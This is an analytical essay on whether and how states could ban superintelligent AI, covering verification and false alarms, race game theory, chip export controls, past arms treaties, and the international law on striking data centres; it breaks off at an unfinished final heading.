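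Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect spying on a rival's project to be relatively easy. A good deal of evidence supports them. The largest sites are impossible to hide, and laboratories leak information. Even AI Frontiers calls security at Western laboratories "shockingly lax". Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models. If so, it can test those models directly, which is far better than guessing from photographs. American analysts can likewise study the many models that Chinese companies release openly.

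Leaks do not help both sides equally. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, and they have no obligation to release their best models. A state can also hide the scale of a very large programme. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to develop them, and Western governments did not grasp how large the effort was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

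For now, a frontier project probably cannot hide its existence, but it may be able to hide how close it is to success. A state deciding whether to attack needs to know how close the project is. Stealing the rival's model weights would help, but the state would learn only what the rival had on the day of the theft.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose analysts assess 2,000 suspected sites, of which 100 (5%) are in breach. They correctly flag 80% of the sites in breach, or 80 sites, and wrongly flag 10% of the 1,900 innocent ones, or 190 sites. Only 80 of the 270 flagged sites, about 30%, are therefore in breach. A government that bombed every flagged site would hit more than two innocent sites for each one in breach, and would miss 20 sites that are in breach.

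If *p* is the share of sites in breach, *c* the share of breaches caught and *f* the share of innocent sites flagged, the chance that a flagged site is in breach is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The result depends heavily on *f* because there are so many innocent sites. The table compares the effects of better detection and fewer false alarms when *p* is 5%.

| Assessment | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is in breach |
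|---|---|---|---|
| From outside: catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Better detection: catches 95%, wrongly flags 10% | 95 | 190 | 33% |
| Inspectors admitted: catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 80 | 38 | 68% |
| Inspectors admitted: catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 80 | 19 | 81% |

Catching almost every breach barely raises the figure, while admitting inspectors who can clear innocent sites more than doubles it. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured real ones for AI. Still, an innocent state that wants to avoid an attack has a reason to let inspectors in, and a state that refuses them looks more suspicious. But refusal is weak evidence of guilt if the site also holds military secrets.

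A second assessment would also help if its errors were independent of the first's, which they would not be if two agencies relied on the same informant. Applied to the 270 flagged sites, another independent test of the same quality would flag 64 of the guilty and 19 of the innocent, raising the share of flagged sites that are guilty to 77%.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, with some dissent, that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence held him and refused the Americans direct access, but the Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated almost a hundred reports based on his claims, which he had made up. The nuclear case relied on aluminium tubes that the CIA thought were for enriching uranium.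 Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets. Data centres present the same difficulty as the tubes because they also have both permitted and forbidden uses.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the war, but found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Hans Blix, who led them, later said that intelligence tips had led to finds at only three sites, and that none of the finds were weapons of mass destruction. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded thirteen days later. American investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and a presidential commission called US intelligence agencies "dead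 wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

Inspections worked in Iraq but did not prevent the war. Officials in Washington took the empty sites as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things, and by that reasoning no inspection could have cleared it. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Western agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and Saddam Hussein had kept people guessing about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could cause similar confusion. Panda warns that governments find it harder to set aside worst cases as the stakes rise, and in a race to superintelligence the stakes would be extremely high.

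### Watching small experiments

An agency enforcing a ban on small-scale research could not rely on the clues that large sites provide. An experiment of 10²⁰ operations, enough to try a new training method on a small model, takes one H100 about three days. A good gaming computer could do it in two or three weeks. To detect such work, the agency would have to monitor what people do on ordinary machines and what they write to one another.

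In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how far such monitoring might have to go. He imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Guarding uranium would then be useless, and a city would survive only if the authorities stopped everyone who wanted to destroy it. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" that might do this, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers examine whatever is flagged. He argues that if technology ever gives small groups that much destructive power, civilisation may need policing of this kind to survive. He also accepts that such a system could help a despot take or keep power.

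Whether AI research belongs in that category depends on whether small experiments can produce superintelligence by themselves. If a large final run is still needed, it may be enough to monitor large runs and leave the experiments alone. That approach becomes less safe as the final run gets smaller.

Some advocates of a halt do want to verify limits on research. *Article IX* (If Anyone Builds It), part of a model treaty published alongside a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would have the parties report what they learn to an executive council while keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Its commentary suggests that states consider treating a researcher's deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The confidentiality clause limits what the council's reports disclose, but those who collect the information would still have it, and a government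 could use it against dissidents or commercial rivals.

The ratio of false alarms to real detections also gets much worse. Suppose 100,000 people have the skills to do forbidden research and 20 of them are doing it. An assessment as accurate as the one from outside would flag 16 offenders and almost 10,000 innocent people, so investigators would look into more than 600 people for each offender they caught. Safety researchers would probably be over-represented among the innocent people flagged, since they read the same papers and run similar experiments. People who expect surveillance also change what they read. Jon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet monitoring, although reading those articles was legal.

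A supporter of a research ban could argue that only a few thousand specialists are likely to advance the frontier, and that interviewing them would intrude far less than monitoring everybody. Such interviews are a reasonable way to slow the field, but they would not catch an unknown student with a gaming computer.

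## Getting states to join and obey without force

A ban binds only the states that join it, and a government might stay out even if inspectors could catch every breach. It may prefer everyone stopping to everyone racing, but fear that stopping alone would be worse than both.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the choice of how fast to develop AGI as a game between two countries. Each picks either a careful pace or a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing what the other has picked. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country facing a faster one has a smaller chance, *x*. If either picks the faster pace, both lose *c*, the harm from catastrophes such as losing control of the AGI.

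Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2. A country that races alone can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − *c*, or 8.4 − *c*. The table shows one country's expected payoffs when the race is mainly a contest for a prize (*c* = 1) and when it carries a large shared risk (*c* = 4).

| This country's choice | *c* = 1, other holds back | *c* = 1, other races | *c* = 4, other holds back | *c* = 4, other races |
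|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 2.6 | 6 | −0.4 |
| Race | 7.4 | 5 | 4.4 | 2 |

When the loss *c* is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 5, although both would have got 6 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises do little to prevent it because each side gains by breaking them. When *c* is 4, each country does best by matching the other's choice, so it should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to do so. With these prizes, the required probability is 2.4 / *c*. It falls to 10% when *c* is 24, and when *c* is below 2.4, a country does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back.

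The model assumes that both governments see the same risk. If one thinks *c* is 1 and the other thinks it is 4, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will race too. Convincing only Washington or only Beijing of the danger would therefore achieve little.

The careful countries in this game still get AGI, which is why holding back together is worth as much as 6. Under a ban, nobody would get it. If life without AGI were worth 3 to each country, a country would do better by racing alone than by keeping the ban, even with *c* at 4, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. A moratorium that offers AGI later should be easier to keep than a permanent ban.

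Abraham and colleagues extend the game over many rounds, so that if one country cheats, another can punish it by racing in the next round. This threat weakens as AGI comes closer, because there is no next round once somebody has AGI.

### Does a race defeat itself?

American advocates of racing to build superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) accept both assumptions and argue that they undermine the case for racing.

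If China and Russia believed that an American project would leave them defenceless, they would have reason to attack it before it was finished. They might refrain for one of three reasons. They might not understand what superintelligence meant, in which case they would not be racing. Washington might be able to hide its progress, though Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely for such a large project. Or China and Russia might expect to win the race, in which case the American lead would be too small to leave time for safety work.

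The next danger is loss of control. To beat every army and every rival AI at once, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving its makers little time to learn how to control it. Losing control of a system that powerful would be about as bad as an accident could be. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of their own country as easily as a foreign one, which could threaten the democracy the project was meant to defend.

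Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma like the game with the large shared risk. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't fit the argument in their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine. They infer that a treaty would need little enforcement, and that fear that a secret project might cause a war could be enough.

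That one-in-nine figure depends on treating holding back alone as barely worse than racing together, which fits poorly with the premise that the winner could overpower everybody else. If holding back alone were worth −50, a state would need to be about 86% sure that the other would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race would be almost as ruinous as holding back alone, which would keep the required trust low. But a government that thinks it would probably win, and probably keep control, won't agree that a race would be so ruinous.

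In one example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that holding back leaves a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. The United States therefore decides to build. A treaty would change that decision only if it cut the 20% to below 10%, and how far it could do so depends on verification.

The argument also doesn't apply to ordinary competition. If a government wants better weapons and a larger share of the market but doesn't expect to dominate the world, its rivals have less reason to attack, development may be slow enough for safety work to keep up, and racing may well benefit it. Katzke and Futerman accept that pursuing a general technological lead is different from racing to superintelligence, though in practice the same companies do both, using the same chips.

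The state in second place may be the hardest to recruit, even if the leader sincerely intends to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a leader and a laggard in its model, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper is a preprint, and some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Suppose that the winner takes all, that there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, and that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The paper's formulas then imply that two evenly matched states would both hold back if they trusted each other. But if the leader is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning at equal speed, it holds back whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races whatever the leader does. The laggard would hold back only if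 it thought a catastrophe was at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

### Penalties, licences, chips and trade

Governments can try to change these payoffs by making it less worthwhile to race for AGI. The mildest measures target a government's own citizens and companies, while harsher ones target other states.

Any government, democratic or authoritarian, can threaten people on its own territory with prison, as the Sanders and Casar bill would. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had produced the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison. A commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank, proposes that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states. Criminal penalties fail when the work can move abroad, as Google could move DeepMind's from London to California. They also fail when the state itself decides to build superintelligence,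 since it won't prosecute its own engineers.

Licensing lets a regulator stop a company before it does any harm. The companies it applies to need large sites, electricity and customers, so they have something to lose. Licensing is most likely to fail because a regulator in another country is lax. Shipowners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia partly because the rules suit them, and an AI company could choose a country for the same reason. States could partly address this by copying aviation. American officials assess how well other countries supervise their airlines, and airlines from a country that fails can't add routes to the United States. States that licensed AI could similarly refuse to do business with companies from states that did not.

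One state can use export controls on chips to put pressure on another without force. The United States can apply them with help from Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

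Smuggling is only one way around the American chip controls. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H800, to fit under the limit, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a third country. And the US government can loosen the controls itself, as when Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. Wiblin thinks both parties in the new Congress would probably vote to restore and strengthen the controls, and that this would improve America's bargaining position if it wanted a treaty. It might, because Washington would have something to trade. But while American companies keep pushing ahead, Beijing has little reason to see the controls as anything but an attempt to win the AI race.

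Sanctions extend the pressure to banks, officials and unrelated trade. The United States can impose them on almost anyone because so much business is done in dollars. The UN Security Council can oblige every member state to join in, but China and the United States can each veto that. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues judged about a third of some 200 cases at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five, partly because force had decided many of the others. Large targets can also retaliate. After Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, and some carmakers had to stop production lines within weeks.

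The most severe measure short of force is to exclude a country from supply chains. A coalition would refuse it chips, the machines that make them, spare parts, software updates and cloud services. The United States did much of this to one company, Huawei, and by late 2020 had cut it off from TSMC's factories. Huawei's phone business collapsed, but in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. Exclusion therefore delays the target, in that case by about three years, and pushes it to build its own industry. It does little to stop a project that already has its chips, because they keep working. It would also be harder to use against the United States. American companies depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, but Taiwan relies on American protection, and it is hard to imagine it cutting them off to enforce a ban.

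### Three earlier bans

Katzke and Futerman draw on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology and when economies and armies don't yet depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could meet both, because it would need unusual sites and nobody relies on it yet. They are right that nobody relies on it, but the sites would help inspectors less, since a company may train its next commercial model in the same building.

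Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of rivals holding back from a shared danger. The example is awkward because the Soviet Union, which helped to sponsor the treaty, broke it with a secret weapons programme. The treaty had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, though they had ended their own programme in 1969. A trust dilemma goes wrong in this way when one side breaks an agreement because it wrongly believes the other is already doing so.

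The Biological Weapons Convention is a good guide to a ban on AI research, which would also cover small laboratories and knowledge with peaceful uses, but a poorer guide to a ban on the largest training runs, which are far easier to detect than a room of fermenters. Joining the convention also required little sacrifice. American generals saw little use for germ weapons, whereas many officials in Washington and Beijing want the most capable AI they can get.

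The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has done better than its critics expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, and today nine do. Members that gave up the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power, and many already had an American promise of protection. Supporters of an AI ban could offer similar benefits, such as access to safe AI systems, to states that give up frontier training. Chips, like uranium, are also scarce, physical and countable.

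The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the most powerful states first. A further weakness is that members can leave, as North Korea did. It joined in 1985, fell out with inspectors in the early 1990s, announced its exit in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions have not made it disarm, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

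A state may leave the treaty with three months' notice. Developing a bomb from scratch takes years, but three months could be ample for a large AI training run. A state with 100,000 H100s, all bought for permitted work, could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, thirty times the American bill's threshold. An AI treaty would need a much longer notice period, or a limit on the chips that any member could hold.

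Biologists once halted some research without a treaty. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes from cancer viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. In 1976 the US government issued safety guidelines for the research it funded.

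Like those biologists, many AI researchers fear their own work. But few laboratories could do the DNA experiments in 1974, most depended on public grants, and there was hardly an industry to object. The halt was also short and covered only certain experiments. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Roussel and colleagues, and no leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company within four months.

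Some company leaders say they would stop if others did. Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if other companies and countries followed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that even worried developers keep racing because they fear a rival would continue, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Both accounts could describe the game with the large shared risk. A government that stopped every company at once would solve that problem within its own borders, but not between countries.

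### The politics in late 2026

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act before another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026). Several AI company heads had just called for a slower pace. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down does nothing about the danger of reaching superintelligence. He wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence that leaves other AI alone, starting with bilateral agreements. He thinks an American ban must come with a policy to prevent and deter superintelligence everywhere else.

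He had argued in Persuasion that time is running out, because such projects could become too small to monitor within a few years. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply also published in Persuasion, argues that AI is much more likely to help against threats such as new viruses and climate change than to wipe anyone out. For a government that believes this, *c* is small and racing is the sensible choice, so the disagreement about extinction is also about which game the states are playing.

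Miotti points to a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament on 8 September. According to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, the bill defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities". Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

The American elections in November 2026 improved the prospects of AI legislation, but probably not enough for a ban. Wiblin gives the Democrats at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 senators to get to a vote, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Wiblin thinks that is probably achievable for an AI bill. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 40 and 11 more than those figures. A ban would need even more Republican votes, because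 not every Democrat would support it.

Public opinion favours some restraint. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too fast and 2% too slowly. He expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan after the next serious incident, and guesses that only something at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in would change Trump's mind or produce a majority that could override him. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If Congress has not passed the Sanders and Casar bill by 3 January, when the new members take their seats, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

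Trump will be president throughout the new Congress. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports. His opposition matters even more for a treaty than for a law, because Congress can override a veto but only the president can negotiate and ratify a treaty.

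China has not offered to stop either. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control and supports an international body under the United Nations, but it does not propose a halt. In August 2025 the Chinese cabinet set a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Much of that is ordinary commercial AI, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba has announced a route to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

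The 2023 initiative also opposes countries using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt AI supply chains. Beijing would probably reject chip controls that enforced a ban unless it had helped write the rules and they applied to American companies too.

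## Who could lawfully authorise force

Some governments may refuse to join a ban, whatever its members offer or threaten. Yudkowsky addressed that case in a March 2023 Time article. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and keep lowering the limit on training compute as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should also say openly that they would run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

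Some readers thought Yudkowsky was asking for nuclear strikes. He replied on Twitter that he meant conventional strikes, which the alliance's members should carry out even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation. He said he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also conceded that most arms-control agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance threatening to bomb outsiders would be extraordinary.

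Much of his clarification was about giving clear warning. He argued that if the United States, Britain and China believed a large Russian cluster might kill everyone, and would bomb it whatever Russia threatened, they should make sure Russia knew this well in advance, even if they were wrong about the danger. Otherwise Russia might build the cluster expecting them to back down. He makes the same argument about North Korea in the 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. His historical example is Saddam Hussein, who is thought to have invaded Kuwait in 1990 after misreading American diplomats.

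### Force in the MIRI draft

Article XII of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let a member take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was trying, or about to try, to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

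The attacker would have to state publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as aggression. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they would have to assist "reasonable measures" against outsiders, or at least not get in the way, but would have no duty to attack outsiders themselves.

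Nobody would have to approve an attack beforehand. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would review it afterwards and could call for sanctions if it found the attack unnecessary or disproportionate. According to MIRI, the council acts by unanimous consensus. If that rule covers these reviews, either country could block a finding against itself.

Arms-control agreements usually don't state threats of attack explicitly. The draft treaty's commentary argues that doing so would let members and outsiders know what to expect, and would allow the treaty to set limits on the attacks.

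### The law on going to war

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. In an article on superintelligence and war, Carayannis and Draper give the two exceptions as self-defence and military measures that the Security Council endorses. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. The public warnings that Yudkowsky recommends therefore need the same legal basis as the airstrikes.

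The Security Council has the broadest authority. Under Chapter VII of the Charter it can declare something a threat to peace, impose sanctions, and authorise force if it thinks sanctions are not enough. It does not have to wait for an attack, and its decisions bind states that have signed no other treaty on the subject. In 2004 it ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, and it could do something similar for superintelligence. Such a decision takes nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members. A coalition led by the United States and China would have two permanent members on its side, but Russia, Britain or France could still block it. The council might well authorise a strike on a weak, isolated country, but it would never authorise one on a permanent member, which would use its veto.

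States do not need a Security Council vote to act in self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", but states disagree about whether they may act before the attack comes. Those that believe they may usually cite an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

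A training run that will finish in three months does not meet Webster's standard, and an accident in a foreign laboratory would not be an armed attack. The MIRI draft nevertheless invokes Article 51 and argues that the scale and speed of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions".

A state's best legal argument for attacking a rival AGI project is probably that it had no later chance to defend itself. The American and British governments read imminence more loosely than Webster did, and they consider whether a state will get another opportunity to act in self-defence. If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it was running, the last opportunity would come during training, or earlier. But even this looser reading requires that somebody is preparing an attack, and the state would have to know that this training run, rather than the next one or somebody else's, was the dangerous one.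 In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general said that states should take serious but non-imminent threats to the Security Council rather than act alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

International law can excuse an otherwise illegal act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, even when the peril is not an attack. Lawyers call this necessity, and they cite the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in March 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. The case is only a partial precedent for bombing a data centre that might produce an uncontrollable AI, because the tanker's crew had left and it lay on no other state's territory. Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of the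 most basic rules of international law, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them.

Many governments regard a cyberattack as a use of force if its effects resemble those of a bomb, so one that started a fire in a data centre would probably count. One that quietly spoiled a training run might not, although it could still break the rule against interfering in another state's affairs.

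### What a treaty can and cannot permit

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a state that never accepted the MIRI draft's limits could not violate them. Members could promise not to punish one another for bombing such a state, but they could not waive its right not to be bombed. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter also override duties under any other treaty.

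A state that joins a treaty banning AI research can agree in advance to some use of force on its own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Lawyers dispute whether such consent still counts if the government objects at the time of the intervention.

Cyprus shows how a member might abuse such a clause. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence and constitution, and each reserved the right to act alone, but only to restore the arrangements the treaty had set up. Turkey relied on that clause when it invaded in 1974 after a coup, and its troops are still there. The MIRI draft forbids permanent occupation more explicitly but, like the 1960 treaty, it lets the state that wants to attack make the first judgement about whether force is justified.

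The draft cites as precedents Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. The last three are good evidence that powerful states do such things, but not that the law allows them to. Chapter VII is a legal basis, but it gives the decision to the Security Council, whereas the draft's Article XII gives it to each member separately.

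### Osirak

Yudkowsky cites as a precedent Israel's air attack of 7 June 1981 on Osirak, an unfinished reactor near Baghdad. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days later all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*. The resolution condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and noted that Iraq, unlike Israel, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

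The resolution imposed no sanctions, and the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her reasoning would leave room for a strike made as a last resort, as the MIRI draft requires. Other members condemned the attack more broadly. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria and the council did nothing. This is weak evidence that states had become more tolerant of such attacks, because Syria denied that the building was a reactor and Israel did not admit the attack until 2018.

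Osirak is a poor legal precedent for bombing a data centre. No member of the Security Council voted to accept Israel's claim of self-defence, even though a reactor that could make plutonium has a much clearer connection to a future attack than a training run does.

### Punishment without a veto

In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with no veto over punishing violators. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls took effect. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN's new atomic energy commission, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. He attacked the veto because the Charter allowed penalties only if all five great powers agreed, according to a cable from the Australian foreign minister, Evatt. The Spectator (1946) quoted him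 as insisting that the veto must not protect states that broke their promises about atomic energy, though he would have kept it for everything else.

Time reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up any bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first. Neither changed its position in six months of debate, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, and the plan was effectively dead within months. The dispute over who should disarm first might have ended the plan even without the dispute over the veto. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier American version, thought the talk of swift punishment added nothing and would probably put the Russians off. Punishing a great power for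 building atomic bombs would have meant war, whether or not that power had a veto.

The MIRI draft deals with Baruch's problem by giving the two strongest states a veto over their new council and letting any member attack without the council's approval. Washington and Beijing would find that easier to sign than Baruch's plan. But if one of them broke the agreement, the other would have no new lawful way to force it to stop.

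### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once fighting starts, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so whether an attack is legal under these rules does not depend on whether the attacker went to war lawfully. Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 led several lawyers to ask how these rules apply to cloud computing.

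Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* gives the most detailed answer on when a data centre is a lawful target. Every object is either civilian or a military objective. A data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. Planned use counts as well as present use. A centre that processes intelligence or runs military AI would qualify, but one that only stores personnel files for park rangers would not.

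Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, told The Intercept (2026) that a data centre supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract is targetable. Just Security adds that the particular building has to serve the armed forces, so a contract with its owner is not enough. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* distinguishes centres that armed forces own or operate from those that cloud companies run for civilians, but ownership is only an indication of how a centre is used.

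On the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian should presume that it is. Iranian state television said Iran had struck the Amazon centres to identify their role in supporting the enemy, but an attacker must establish that role before striking. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the centres were very likely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful.

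These rules fit the case for a universal ban badly, because they make fear of a rival's military power a stronger ground for attacking a training site than fear of losing control of AI. Suppose a company is training a commercial model that neighbouring countries fear may escape control. The danger may be real, but a model that could kill everyone by accident does not thereby contribute to anyone's military action. The attacker would have a better claim if the company's government planned to use the model in war. An attacker worried about loss of control might argue that any superintelligence would have military uses, but the law requires the attack to offer a definite military advantage, and a guess about what an unfinished model might do does not meet that requirement.

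Many data centres serve several customers. If an air force uses 5% of a building's servers to choose targets, while the rest run banks and hospitals, the whole building is a military objective. The attacker must still take feasible precautions, and must call off the attack if it expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Just Security describes two views on whether damage to the civilian servers counts as civilian harm. The American and Israeli view is that it does not, because an attacker cannot bomb part of the building without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does, so an attacker would also have to consider a narrower method, such as a cyberattack that cut off only the military users. Under both views, civilian harm includes dead staff, damage to neighbouring buildings, and patients who die because a hospital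 loses its systems, if the attacker could have foreseen it. It does not include mere inconvenience, such as a day without online banking.

A strike on one data centre offers less expected military advantage if the army has copies of its data elsewhere, so it can justify less civilian harm. The attacker may struggle to estimate that harm, because cloud companies seldom reveal which services run in which building. Armed forces must also do what they practicably can to keep their work away from civilian systems. SMEX, a digital-rights group in Beirut, argues that nobody should regard data centres as lawful targets, but it also wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep the centres from becoming targets.

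Under the MIRI draft, members must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Existing law is stricter because it forbids an attack, however important the mission, if even the smallest achievable harm to civilians would be excessive.

### Could an illegal attack be legitimate?

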